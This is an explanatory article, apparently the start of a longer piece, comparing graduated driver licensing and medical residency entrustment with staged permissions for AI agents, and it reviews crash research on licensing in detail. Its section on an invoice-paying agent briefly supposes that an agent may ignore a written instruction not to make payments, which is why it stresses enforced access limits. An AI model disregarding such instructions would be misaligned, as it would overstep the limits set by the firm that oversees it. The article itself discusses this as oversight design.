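# Lessons from Graduated Driver Licensing and Medical Residency for Staged AI Agent Autonomy

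## What are graduated licensing, medical entrustment and staged AI autonomy?

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) admits new drivers to the road in steps. They first drive under supervision, then alone under restrictions, and finally with a full licence. Medical residency, the years of clinical training between medical school and independent practice, works similarly, with senior doctors supervising less closely as the trainee becomes ready. Many people now propose the same approach for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by sending messages, changing files or issuing payments. Staged autonomy is the general term for granting permissions in steps, with a condition attached to each.

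Graduated licensing, medical entrustment and staged AI autonomy address much the same problem. People learn to drive well mostly by driving, but beginners endanger themselves and everyone nearby while they learn. Hospitals face this problem with every new resident. Similarly, a firm that buys an AI agent can learn only a limited amount from tests about how the agent will handle real payments.

### The three stages of graduated driver licensing

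According to McKnight's *Elements of Graduated Licensing*, most GDL systems have three levels: a learner's permit, an intermediate licence and a full licence. One example of GDL is Northern Ireland's scheme, which took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers everyone whose provisional (learner's) entitlement begins on or after that date. It is the first in the United Kingdom, according to Jervis's *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*.

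A car learner drives under supervision and cannot take the practical test for at least six months. Someone whose entitlement began on 1 October 2026 can take it on 1 April 2027 at the earliest. According to nidirect, the government's public services website, the learner must also pass a theory test and complete a Programme of Training. The learner records the training in a Logbook, where a supervising driver or an approved instructor signs off every module. The Logbook is an app with a browser version. It feeds the test booking system, which opens to learners once they have completed every element, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing* page. People entitled to Carer's Allowance may skip the six-month wait, but not the training. The department allows this because a vulnerable person may need them to have a licence quickly, not because carers are ready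 sooner.

Learners who pass the practical test get a full licence but count as "new drivers" for two years. They display an R plate, with a blue R on white for the first six months and a white R on blue for the other eighteen. During the first six months, a driver under 24 may carry no more than one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 pm and 6 am. Immediate family are exempt, and the limit does not apply if the front-seat passenger is at least 21 and has held a full licence for three years. New drivers may otherwise drive alone at any hour. They may also drive at any speed up to the posted limit, since the scheme drops Northern Ireland's old 45 mph cap on learners and new drivers.

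Breaking the passenger rule or driving without the plate can bring a £1,000 fine and three penalty points. A driver who gets six points within the two years loses the licence and has to take the test again, so two such breaches are enough. Other drivers remove the plates after two years, and the department lists no further test.

The idea is much older than this scheme. *Vehicle and driver licensing*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, dates the country's three-stage system to 1987. Mayhew and Simpson's *Types of Licensing Systems* describes its original form, which applied to drivers aged 15 to 25 and to motorcyclists of any age. They held a learner's licence for six months and then a restricted one for eighteen, with a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am and no passengers unless an experienced driver sat in front. An accredited training course cut the learner period to three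 months, and an advanced course halved the restricted period.

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) in the United States is usually dated to 1996, when Florida set up the first full programme, although Maryland had tried a partial version in 1979, with a night curfew for young drivers. A few states already had some elements of GDL by 1996. Williams, McCartt and Sims (2016), in *History and current status of state graduated driver licensing (GDL) laws*, found that all the others adopted at least one element between 1996 and 2006, such as a learner period of at least two months or a minimum number of supervised practice hours. Researchers have since linked GDL to fewer crashes.

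### Residency and the entrustable professional activity

ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, makes "graded authority and responsibility for patient care" a core tenet of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026). Residents treat real patients under the supervision of senior doctors, with what ACGME calls conditional independence.

A hospital still has to decide what to grade. A medical licence covers too much for one teacher to judge, and general abilities such as communication or professionalism can feel remote from the work on a ward. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, proposed something in between, the entrustable professional activity (EPA). An EPA is a defined unit of clinical work that a trainee may do with less supervision once supervisors judge the trainee ready. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable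 professional activity*, stress that an EPA describes the work rather than the trainee's knowledge or skills. The work must also contribute to care without needing to be checked again. If a supervisor always reviews a student's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, the student is doing a useful exercise but not an EPA. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a second check is doing a very small EPA.

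Ten Cate and Taylor set out five levels of supervision. One of the examples in ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) is lumbar puncture in a child, in which the doctor passes a needle between the bones of the lower back to draw off spinal fluid. A resident would move through the levels like this:

1. The resident watches.
2. The resident does the puncture with a supervisor in the room, ready to step in.
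3. The resident does it with the supervisor out of the room but quickly available.
4. The resident does it unsupervised, with at most distant oversight.
5. The resident supervises a more junior trainee who is doing it.

Entrustment levels are assigned for each task, so the same resident may be at level 4 for one procedure and level 2 for another. A driving licence is much coarser. The same level number may also mean different things in different hospitals or studies. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, which followed residents at 15 programmes, used a scale on which level 4 still involves indirect supervision, with discussion of selected complex cases. Level 5 means working without supervision, and the scale has no level for supervising others.

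An entrustment decision is a judgement that a trainee may do a given activity at a given level of supervision. Many are ad hoc, as when a senior doctor tells a resident to admit a patient and, if the patient is stable, to go over the case in the morning. The formal kind, which medical educators call summative, gives the resident standing permission to see such patients alone. It works like a credential, and ten Cate and Taylor want it based on several sources of evidence. In both cases the supervisor predicts how the resident will handle the next patient and accepts some risk on that patient's behalf. Ten Cate adds that the decision gives the trainee a right to act as well as recognising an ability, so the supervisor should also weigh integrity, reliability and humility, which a test of technique would not measure.

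Entrustment can also weaken with time or a change of setting. Ten Cate and Taylor describe a resident who has reached level 4 for complicated births in a general hospital and then moves to a referral centre that sees only highly complex patients. That resident may need to return to level 2 or 3 for a time. Ten Cate and Taylor also recommend an expiry period for each EPA, after which doctors who have not practised the activity should either give it up or work under supervision until they regain trust. The training institution cannot enforce this, so the expiry date is only a signal unless a regulator adopts it.

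### What an AI agent is allowed to do

An AI agent's permissions are the actions its owner allows it to take. With permission to read, for example, an agent that handles supplier invoices for an accounts office can open the invoice inbox and the ledger and report that a bill is overdue. With permission to draft, it can also fill in a payment form, which a clerk checks and submits. With permission to act with approval, it submits the payment, and the payment software holds it until the clerk agrees. With permission to act alone, it sends the payment before anyone has checked it, perhaps only for sums under £500 and only to suppliers the firm has paid before. Researchers and companies have published similar numbered scales of agent autonomy.

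By ten Cate and Taylor's standard, only the agent that acts alone is doing entrusted work, because in every other case a clerk checks the payment first. This assumes that the clerk does check. A clerk who has to submit a form will probably read at least some of it, but one who only has to click "approve" may not when eighty payments are waiting.

A permission's strength also depends on how the owner enforces it. If the firm's administrator gives the agent a login that can read the ledger but not make payments, the agent cannot pay anyone with that login, whatever text it produces. A written instruction not to make payments is weaker because the agent may not follow it. The night-time passenger limit is similarly weak because nothing in the car stops a new driver from carrying more passengers than allowed, and the Department for Infrastructure expects parents and young people themselves to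 do most of the enforcing.

### The four parts of a staged scheme

Any such scheme has to settle four things. Permission is what the person or system may do. Supervision is who watches, how closely, and whether they can step in. The advancement trigger is the condition for moving to the next stage, such as time served, a test, a clean record or a supervisor's judgement. Demotion is the loss of permissions after an error, a violation or a change in the system.

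| | New car driver, Northern Ireland | Resident, lumbar puncture in a child | Invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Driving; after the test, driving alone with a night-time passenger limit for under-24s | The whole procedure, from level 2 upwards | Read, draft, pay with approval, pay alone |
| Supervision | A supervising driver until the test, nobody afterwards | In the room, then nearby, then distant | A clerk approves every payment, later only checks a sample |
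| Advancement trigger | Six months, theory test, signed Logbook and practical test; after that, time | Judgement of supervisors or a committee | Whatever the firm chooses, such as 200 payments without an error |
| Demotion | Loss of licence and a retest at six points | Closer supervision after a move to harder cases or a long gap | The administrator withdraws the login after an error or a change of model |

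Permission and supervision can change separately. In Northern Ireland, supervision ends the day a driver passes the practical test, but a modest limit on permission remains. In the hospital, the procedure stays the same from level 2 to level 4 and only the supervisor's distance changes. The owner of an invoice agent could raise the payment ceiling while a clerk still approves everything, or keep the ceiling low and stop checking.

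Schemes also differ in how much they rely on demotion. Mayhew and Simpson describe an older arrangement, the probationary licence, which relies on it almost entirely. New drivers get full privileges at once but lose them after fewer offences than an experienced driver would. The GDL model that Mayhew and Simpson sketch is far stricter than Northern Ireland's. A driver needs a record free of violations and crashes to leave each of the early stages, may face a hazard perception test or an advanced road test at the end, and can be sent back to the beginning for a violation or crash in the third stage. No jurisdiction had adopted this model when they wrote.

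### Exposure, learning and screening

A staged scheme can reduce harm in three ways. It can make the risky activity happen less often or in safer conditions (an exposure effect), help the person or system become better at the activity (a learning effect), or identify those who are not ready and hold them back (a screening effect).

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 new drivers make 80,000 daytime trips and 20,000 night trips a month, with one crash per 10,000 trips by day and three per 10,000 by night. They would have 8 crashes by day and 6 at night, for a total of 14. If a night curfew led them to cancel all their night trips, the total would fall to 8, but nobody would become a better driver. Training that cut the risk of every trip by about 43 per cent would also reduce the total to 8, without cancelling any trips. If 100 of the drivers were responsible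 for 6 of the 14 crashes, a test that kept exactly those 100 off the road would have the same effect.

The monthly crash count is the same in each case while the curfew is in force, so it can't be used to distinguish them until the curfew ends. After it ends, the count under the curfew case returns to 14 unless the drivers have improved in the meantime. With training, the count stays at 8 as long as the drivers keep their skill. With screening, it stays at 8 as long as the 100 drivers remain off the road or are safer when they return.

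One rule can work in several ways, so the mechanism can rarely be inferred from the rule alone. McKnight lists a compulsory wait before retaking a failed test under both reduced exposure, because it keeps unqualified applicants from driving on their own, and improved proficiency, because it gives them time to practise. The wait also screens applicants, though McKnight has no separate heading for screening. McKnight's third heading is motivation. Drivers who want their restrictions lifted, or who fear losing the licence, may take more care without having gained any skill. Motivation is best kept separate from learning, and it works only on someone who minds losing the licence.

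The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Mayhew and Simpson point out that suspending novices' licences deprives them of practice they need, so a scheme that screens harshly may teach less. They see the aim of GDL as changing the conditions in which beginners drive without reducing how much they drive. McKnight thinks some provisions seem mainly to discourage people from getting a licence at all, which a higher licensing age would do just as well.

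What is worth copying from a scheme depends on which effect produces its benefit. If the scheme works by limiting exposure, the benefit lasts only as long as the limits do, and some trips or tasks go undone. A learning effect requires real practice during the restricted stage and a learner who can improve from it. Screening can work even if nobody improves, but only if the advancement trigger picks out the right cases. A firm that borrows the six-month wait for its invoice agent will get six months of reduced exposure. Whether the agent is any safer to leave unsupervised after that depends on what changed, or what the firm found out, during the wait.

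## Does graduated driver licensing reduce crashes?

Nearly every study finds that GDL reduces crashes among 16-year-olds, and they disagree mainly about how much. It is less clear whether GDL makes teenagers as a group safer. A large American study found fewer fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds but more among 18- and 19-year-olds, and the increase offset about three-quarters of the reduction.

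### What the reviews found

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review of 34 studies covering 21 programmes, 16 of them in the United States. Crash rates fell in every place that adopted GDL. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year, with results ranging from 8 to 27 per cent. Injury crashes fell by a median of 21 per cent, with results ranging from 2 to 46 per cent.

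Each median comes from only five studies, and the results varied too much for the reviewers to combine them. The 15.5 per cent figure is therefore the middle result, and GDL may have a quite different effect in the next place that tries it. Stronger programmes seemed to prevent more deaths, but the reviewers could not tell which restrictions mattered most. The review's citation is dated 2022, but its searches ended in 2009.

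*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined five GDL studies and estimated 19 per cent fewer crashes (95 per cent confidence interval, 12 to 25 per cent). It rated the evidence as low quality because of weaknesses in the study designs.

Crashes per head are the number of crashes divided by the number of people of a given age, including those who do not drive. A fall in this rate therefore includes any reduction in crashes that comes from 16-year-olds driving less because they have to wait for a licence.

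### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Many GDL studies compare crashes before and after a law took effect. This comparison can show that crashes fell after the law, but not how many there would have been without it. Researchers have to estimate that number from other data, often crashes among older drivers whom the law does not affect.

Comparing young drivers with older ones can considerably change the estimate of how much GDL reduces crashes. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* describes a study by Kaafarani and colleagues of a 2007 GDL law. Crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17 and by 25 per cent among those aged 18 to 20. But they also fell by 15 per cent among drivers aged 25 to 29, few of whom are beginners. If crashes among the younger drivers would also have fallen by 15 per cent without the law, the law accounts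 for a fall of about 26 per cent in the youngest group and 12 per cent in the middle one.

The general trend in crashes can also hide a benefit of GDL. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) followed new drivers in California and North Carolina for three years from the day they could drive alone. In North Carolina, 43.2 per cent of those licensed at 16 before GDL crashed within three years, compared with 39.7 per cent of those licensed at 16 under GDL. The share fell by about the same proportion, from 22.4 to 20.5 per cent, among new drivers aged 25 to 54, whom GDL did not cover.

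In California, the crash rate rose by about 4 per cent among the older beginners and fell by about 2 per cent among drivers licensed at 16, so a simple comparison probably understates GDL's effect there. Foss and colleagues tried to adjust the California results for the trend, but the adjusted figures made little sense, so they published the unadjusted ones with a warning. The results for both states also leave out any crashes that GDL prevented by keeping people in the learner stage for longer.

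National totals are harder still to interpret. *Teenagers* (Weast), a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that American teenage crash deaths fell by half between 1996 and 2024, from 5,819 to 2,899. GDL spread over those years, but cars also became safer. Electronic stability control, for example, has been standard since the 2012 model year. More recently, deaths among drivers aged 15 to 20 hardly changed, from 2,156 in 2023 to 2,162 in 2024, according to *Young Drivers* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

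### Fatal crashes across all US states

States adopted GDL at different times, which allows a better comparison. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, JAMA, 2011) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1986 to 2007.

They classified every state in every quarter by its licensing rules, which gave 4,488 state-quarters for each age. A stronger GDL programme had a learner period of at least three months, followed by limits on both night driving and passengers. A weaker programme had only one of the two limits. The comparison group was state-quarters with none of these rules. The researchers adjusted for differences between states, long-term trends, season, unemployment, fuel use and other traffic laws. They also adjusted for the fatal crash rates of adult drivers in the same state, which should account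 for things like bad weather or a change in policing.

The rate ratio for each age is the fatal crash rate per head under GDL divided by the rate without it. Under stronger programmes, the ratio was 0.74 at age 16 (a rate 26 per cent lower) and 1.12 at age 18 (12 per cent higher). For ages 16 to 19 together it was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm.

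The adjustments change the results substantially. Before adjustment, the rate for ages 16 to 19 was 47.2 per 100,000 people a year without any GDL elements and 29.7 under stronger programmes, a difference of 37 per cent. Adjustment reduced the difference to 3 per cent. At 18 the unadjusted rate was 29 per cent lower under stronger programmes, but the adjusted rate was higher. The rise at 18 is therefore only as reliable as the statistical model. In *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, the doctoral dissertation behind the JAMA paper, Masten (2011) tried leaving out the adult crash rates or using only some adult age groups. The estimates for the different licensing systems changed by less than 10 per cent.

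Masten, Foss and Marshall also converted the ratios into counts of fatal crash involvements for 1996 to 2007. An involvement is one driver in one fatal crash, so a crash between two teenage drivers counts twice. A ratio of 0.74 means that roughly 74 drivers were in fatal crashes for every 100 who would have been without GDL. For stronger and weaker programmes combined, they estimated 1,348 fewer involvements at age 16 and 1,086 more at 18. A draft of the paper, reprinted in Masten's dissertation, adds 432 fewer at 17 and 257 more at 19. Across the four ages, that makes 1,780 fewer and 1,343 more, a net reduction of 437.

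The dissertation gives a larger net saving of 544. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Age | Rate ratio, stronger GDL (95% interval) | Change in involvements, JAMA paper: GDL | Change in involvements, dissertation: GDL only | Change in involvements, dissertation: all special teen licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) | −1,348 | −1,316 | −1,494 |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01) | −432 | −452 | −768 |
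| 18 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | +1,086 | +1,082 | +1,381 |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) | +257 | +216 | +338 |
| 16 to 19 | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03) | −437 | −470 | −544 |

The figure of 544 includes two-stage systems, such as a compulsory learner period with no restrictions afterwards. Without them, the dissertation's saving is 470. The remaining gap of 33 probably comes from a small difference between the models, since the dissertation separated short learner periods from long ones in the two-stage systems and the paper did not. (The last column is out by one because of rounding.)

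These totals are all imprecise, because the calculation uses every rate ratio as it stands, including those that could easily be due to chance. Stronger programmes had 16,559 involvements in all, and the rate ratio's interval of 0.92 to 1.03 would mean anything from about 1,400 involvements prevented to about 500 added.

The researchers were positive about GDL. In *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2011), Marshall says GDL programmes "do work" but miss a chance to save more lives among older teenagers. Foss points out that the stronger programmes saved many more 16-year-olds than the weaker ones, without a correspondingly larger increase in fatal crashes at 18. The draft paper argues that the delay would still benefit younger teenagers even if most of the fatal crashes had only moved to a later age.

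Other multi-state studies also found fewer deaths or fatal crashes at age 16, with estimated reductions of 18 to 41 per cent. McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010) report the highest figure in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, for laws they rated "good". Masten thinks their study did the least to rule out other causes. In *Unintended Consequences of Early Driving Access*, Massahi (2025) used differences between states from 1999 to 2020 and concludes that GDL reduces adolescent traffic deaths. Massahi focuses mainly on other causes of death and reports, for example, that drug-related deaths increased among girls aged 15 to 19 in states that allowed learner's permits before 16.

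### Why might fatal crashes rise at 18?

Most states stop applying GDL at 18, so a 16-year-old who dislikes the rules can wait until then to get a license. If many did so, more 18-year-olds would be beginners driving without restrictions. Masten considered this the most likely explanation.

Foss and colleagues found that after graduated driver licensing (GDL) was introduced, the share of new drivers who got their first solo licence at 18 rose from 11 to 15 per cent in California and from 7 to 12 per cent in North Carolina. In California after GDL, 4.5 per cent of those licensed at 18 had a crash involving injury or death within a year, compared with 3.8 per cent of those licensed at 16. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports a similar pattern for crashes generally in Ohio.

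It is harder to show that GDL caused young people to delay getting a licence. Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reported that the share of California's 16-year-olds who got a licence fell from 27 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent in 2007, but the state adopted GDL only in 1998. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, surveyed 1,039 Americans in 2012 and found that 54 per cent had got a licence before 18. Fewer than one in four of the rest gave the special rules for young drivers as an important reason for waiting. They more often mentioned having no car, being able to get around without driving, or the cost.

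In households earning under $20,000 a year, 25 per cent of respondents had a licence before 18, compared with 79 per cent in households earning $100,000 or more. Lack of money would delay driving in states with and without GDL, so it does not easily explain a difference between them. People who named the rules as a reason were hardly more likely than others to get a licence soon after turning 18, which is odd if they had been waiting for the rules to end. A weakness of the survey as a test of the JAMA result is that it took place after the 2008 recession, while the JAMA data end in 2007.

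Masten, Foss and Marshall offer a different explanation, quoted in MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes*. Supervised learners share the work of driving with the adult beside them, and cannot learn what it is like to be fully responsible for the car. GDL postpones solo driving by at least six months, so an 18-year-old may have had less practice driving alone.

If so, people who went through GDL should crash more at 18 than earlier drivers did. The California figures give a rough check, because someone who got a licence at 16 is usually 18 in the third year of solo driving. The share of these drivers who had their first crash in that year fell from 7.6 per cent before GDL to 6.8 per cent under it. For crashes that injured or killed someone, the share fell from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent. This counts against the explanation, at least in California, although the pattern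 might be different for fatal crashes alone, which more often involve drink or speeding and may depend less on practice.

The rise may also be due to chance or to a fault in the model. The interval for stronger programmes starts at 1.01, so it only just excludes no effect. Weaker programmes showed a 10 per cent rise at 18, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.18, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But both estimates come from the same model and comparison group, so a fault in the model or the group could affect both estimates.

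Later research mostly suggests that GDL does not cause a real increase in crashes at 18. Curry, Foss and Williams (2017), in *Graduated Driver Licensing for Older Novice Drivers*, call the evidence mixed and say that more recent studies have not found harm at that age. Foss also co-wrote the JAMA paper, which gives this caution more weight. Weast says the latest work confirms that GDL does not increase crashes among older teenagers. A rise at 18 is therefore possible but not established, while the evidence for a fall at 16 is much stronger.

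### Where the rules continue past 18

New Jersey gives solo licences from 17 and applies its full GDL rules to all new drivers under 21, so they can't avoid the rules by waiting until 18. Curry and colleagues report that crashes per head among 18-year-olds fell by 10 per cent, and late-night crashes by 17 per cent, after the state introduced GDL in 2001. This is the opposite of the national result, although the New Jersey figures cover all crashes, not only fatal ones.

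It would fit the idea that the rise elsewhere comes from people avoiding the rules, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that restrictions protect beginners at 18 much as they do at 16. The New Jersey study counted all 18-year-old drivers together, so it cannot show what happened to the beginners among them. Maryland's evidence is weaker, because a longer learner period for older beginners reduced only minor crashes there, and only when the state extended it from four months to six.

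New Jersey's older beginner drivers seem to need some protection. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (2017) analysed just over a million drivers who got their licences between 2006 and 2014. Those who started at 18 to 20 crashed about as often in their first year as those who started at 17, but much more often late at night. The researchers had no data on how far each group drove. Curry and colleagues report that drivers aged 18 to 20 with a restricted licence usually obeyed its rules, keeping to the passenger limit on more than 90 per cent of trips and to the night limit on more than 95 per cent.

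Queensland, Australia, applies most of its graduated licensing rules to new drivers under 25, and nobody can drive alone before 17. In *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (2018), Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues studied a July 2007 reform that strengthened the state's existing three-stage system. The reform doubled the minimum learner period to 12 months, lowered the minimum learner age by six months to 16, and required 100 logged hours of supervised practice. In their first year of solo driving, drivers could carry only one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am, not counting family. The reform also restricted phone use and high-powered cars.

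The study is an interrupted time series. The researchers fitted a line to the monthly crash rate and let it jump and change slope at the reform:

log(crash rate) = a + b × month + c × reform + d × (month × reform)

"Reform" is 0 before July 2007 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b measures the earlier trend, c any sudden jump, and d any change in the trend. If a reform works gradually, as each new group of learners goes through it, its effect should appear mainly in d.

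After the reform, injury crashes per novice licence fell by 13.1 per cent a year. Serious crashes, those that killed or hospitalised someone, fell by 5.4 per cent a year. But crashes also fell among other drivers. Novices' share of all injury crashes fell by only 3.0 per cent a year, and their share of serious crashes did not detectably change. The novice figures also combine learners with people driving alone. Learners rarely crash, and doubling the learner period probably increased their share of novice licences, which would lower the crash rate per licence even if nobody drove more safely.

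A narrower comparison avoids this problem. It is between provisional drivers, who drive alone under restrictions, and fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29. After the reform, injury crashes fell by 9.3 per cent a year among provisional drivers and by 6.7 per cent among the older group, and neither group had a clear trend beforehand. This suggests a real benefit, though the confidence intervals for the two changes in trend overlap.

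There is much less sign of an effect on serious crashes. The published model implies that these were rising by about 2.2 per cent a year among provisional drivers before the reform, and they fell by 3.6 per cent a year afterwards. Among older drivers, a rise of about 3.0 per cent a year became a fall of 2.4 per cent. The provisional drivers' trend was better than the older drivers' by about 0.9 percentage points before the reform and about 1.2 points after it. The older drivers' trend therefore improved almost as much, although the reform did not cover them.

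Even the smaller estimates may partly reflect events other than the reform. The global recession began soon afterwards and may have reduced driving more among young people, and the researchers had no data on distances driven. In 2006, Queensland's police also changed how they recorded injuries, which may have lowered the count of serious crashes around the time of the reform. Novices' alcohol-related crashes fell by 18.6 per cent a year, although the 2007 reform did not change the alcohol limit. Senserrick and colleagues suggest that the night passenger limit indirectly reduced these crashes, but a general decline in drink-driving could have produced the same fall.

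The ages at which people got provisional licences did not change significantly, so there is no sign that young people in Queensland put off driving, although some may have given up on getting a licence. We would expect this if people delay only when a short wait exempts them from the rules. The study did not report results for 18-year-olds separately, so we cannot tell from it whether Queensland avoided the increase that Masten, Foss and Marshall found in the United States.

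## Do the stages make better drivers, or only reduce driving?

The stages mostly reduce driving. The most direct attempt to separate the two effects found that American GDL laws reduced how much teenagers drove, especially at night, but did not make them safer drivers at the time or later. New drivers improve quickly, but mainly after they start driving alone, and this also happens in places without GDL.

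### Telling less driving from better driving

Crashes per head fall whether the stages make teenagers better drivers or only reduce their driving. Dividing crashes by miles driven would help separate the two effects, but the American travel surveys took place only about every five years and included too few teenagers to give a reliable figure for each state. Crashes per licensed driver are not much better than crashes per head, because a restricted licence allows less driving than a full one.

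*Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2010) estimates both how risky teenage drivers are and how much they drive, using only crash reports. It adapts a method that the economists Levitt and Porter had used to study drunk driving. The method uses only two-car crashes and sorts them by whether the drivers were two teenagers, a teenager and an adult, or two adults.

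Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road divided by the number of adult drivers. Let θ (theta) be a teenager's chance of causing a crash on meeting another car, divided by an adult's chance. If drivers meet at random, meetings between two teenagers are proportional to N², meetings between a teenager and an adult to 2N, and meetings between two adults to 1. Either driver can cause the crash, so the risk at each meeting is proportional to 2θ, 1 + θ and 2 respectively. Multiplying these together and dividing by two gives the expected proportions of the three kinds of crash:

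two teenagers : teenager and adult : two adults = N²θ : N(1 + θ) : 1

Suppose there is one teenage driver for every 20 adults, and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash. The table shows what happens if a law halves teenage driving, or instead makes teenagers as safe as adults.

| | Two teenagers | Teenager and adult | Two adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law (N = 0.05, θ = 3) | 75 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
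| Half as much teenage driving (N = 0.025, θ = 3) | 19 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Teenagers as safe as adults (N = 0.05, θ = 1) | 25 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Halving teenage driving and making teenagers as safe as adults both halve the number of crashes between teenagers and adults, so we can distinguish the two changes only by looking at crashes between two teenagers. Halving teenage driving cuts these crashes to a quarter of their original number, because it halves the chance that each driver is a teenager, while making teenagers as safe as adults cuts them to a third.

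The difference between 19 and 25 is small, so the method needs many crashes, and fatal ones are too rare. In an earlier draft with the same title, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2008) counted about one fatal crash a year between two drivers aged 15 to 17 in an average state. They therefore used all police-reported crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005, or about 99,000 two-car crashes per state each year.

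The counts would also be 75, 2,000 and 10,000 if there were three teenagers for every 20 adults and each teenager were a third as risky as an adult. The method can't rule this out without outside evidence that teenagers are the riskier drivers, though there is plenty of that.

### The equal-mixing assumption

A more serious weakness is the assumption that drivers meet at random, which Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway call equal mixing, so that a teenager is no more likely than an adult to meet another teenager on the road. But teenagers leave school at the same time and drive to the same places, so they have more chances to hit each other.

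The counts provide a check. The square of the number of crashes between teenagers and adults, divided by the product of the other two counts, equals (1 + θ)²/θ, because N cancels out. This ratio is at least 4 for any θ. It is 5.3 in the first two rows of the table and exactly 4 in the last.

The average yearly counts in the 2008 draft were 714 crashes between two teenagers, 10,074 between a teenager and an adult, and 88,320 between two adults. These give a ratio of about 1.6. Equal mixing would have produced at most about 287 crashes between two teenagers, so teenagers clearly cluster in the pooled data.

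Clustering could bias the result toward less driving instead of better driving, which is what Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found. Once the ratio falls below 4, the best-fitting value of θ is 1, however risky teenagers really are. If a law made them safer, the model would record the improvement as less driving.

They tried to avoid the problem by assuming equal mixing only within the same state, year, hour and part of the week. Their results hardly changed when they used broader time periods or separated cities from rural areas. This is somewhat reassuring about time of day but less so about place, because two teenagers leaving the same school car park at the same hour still fall into the same group.

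### What GDL changed

The published study concludes that GDL reduced crashes among drivers aged 15 to 17 by limiting how much they drove. Driving fell mainly at night, and strict laws with night-time limits were the most effective.

According to the draft, the number of teenagers on the road relative to adults fell by 5 per cent during the day and 16 per cent between 9 pm and 5 am, with no statistically significant change in riskiness. Laws without a night-time limit had no detectable effect on how much teenagers drove. Night-time crashes involving at least one teenager fell by 14 per cent, which is close to the fall in night-time driving, so better driving can explain little of the drop.

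The figures for the strictest laws are less consistent. Teenage driving at night fell by an estimated 56 per cent, but night-time crashes involving a teenager fell by only 32 per cent. If teenagers' driving had stayed equally risky, the two falls should have been similar. The 56 per cent estimate is probably too high, although the teenagers who kept driving at night may also have been riskier drivers than those who stopped. However, the estimated fall shrank to 12 per cent when the researchers widened the teenage group to ages 15 to 19, as it should if the law affects only the drivers it covers.

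Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway also studied whether teenagers who went through GDL became better drivers later. Their draft results, which they described as preliminary, suggested that they did. They compared years in which everyone aged 18 to 20 in a state had grown up under GDL with years in which none of them had, and estimated that the GDL group was 25 per cent less risky at night. For ages 18 to 23, they estimated that the GDL group was 27 per cent less risky by day and 23 per cent less risky at night. The analysis left out all crashes involving 15- to 17-year-olds.

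The 2010 article found no improvement after GDL. The published result deserves more weight, but the large change between versions suggests that estimates of later skill depend heavily on how researchers set up the model.

### Fewer licences, fewer deaths

Other data also suggest that GDL works mostly by reducing driving. Because states adopted GDL rules in different combinations, Gilpin (2018), in *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities*, could estimate how each rule affected licences, road deaths and deaths per licensed driver. A conference summary, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, gives the following estimates.

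| Rule | Change in licences | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No solo licence before 16½ or later | −34.9% | −14.0% |
| Limit on night driving | −9.4% | No effect |
| Ban on phone use or texting by teenage drivers | −9.4% | −6.8% |
| Compulsory hours of supervised practice | No effect | +6.9% |

The largest fall in deaths came from a rule that only makes people wait. Deaths fell by less than half as much as licences, possibly because many of those who had to wait would not have driven much anyway. Gilpin estimated deaths per licensed driver directly and found little or no change, so the smaller fall in deaths is not evidence that the remaining drivers became more dangerous.

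The rise in deaths under compulsory practice is hard to explain and may be due to chance or to other differences between the states that adopted the rule. But it is no evidence that the practice made drivers safer.

The estimate for night driving seems to conflict with Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, who found that night-time limits mattered most. But they counted all crashes, only about 0.4 per cent of which were fatal, so a limit could prevent many minor crashes without a detectable effect on deaths.

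Gilpin also found that the effects faded once the rules stopped applying. If GDL had taught lasting skills, deaths should have stayed lower among 18- and 19-year-olds who had been through it. Deaths per licensed driver are an imperfect measure of skill, since the amount people drive can vary, but this evidence supports much the same conclusion without assuming equal mixing.

### A limit that changed habits

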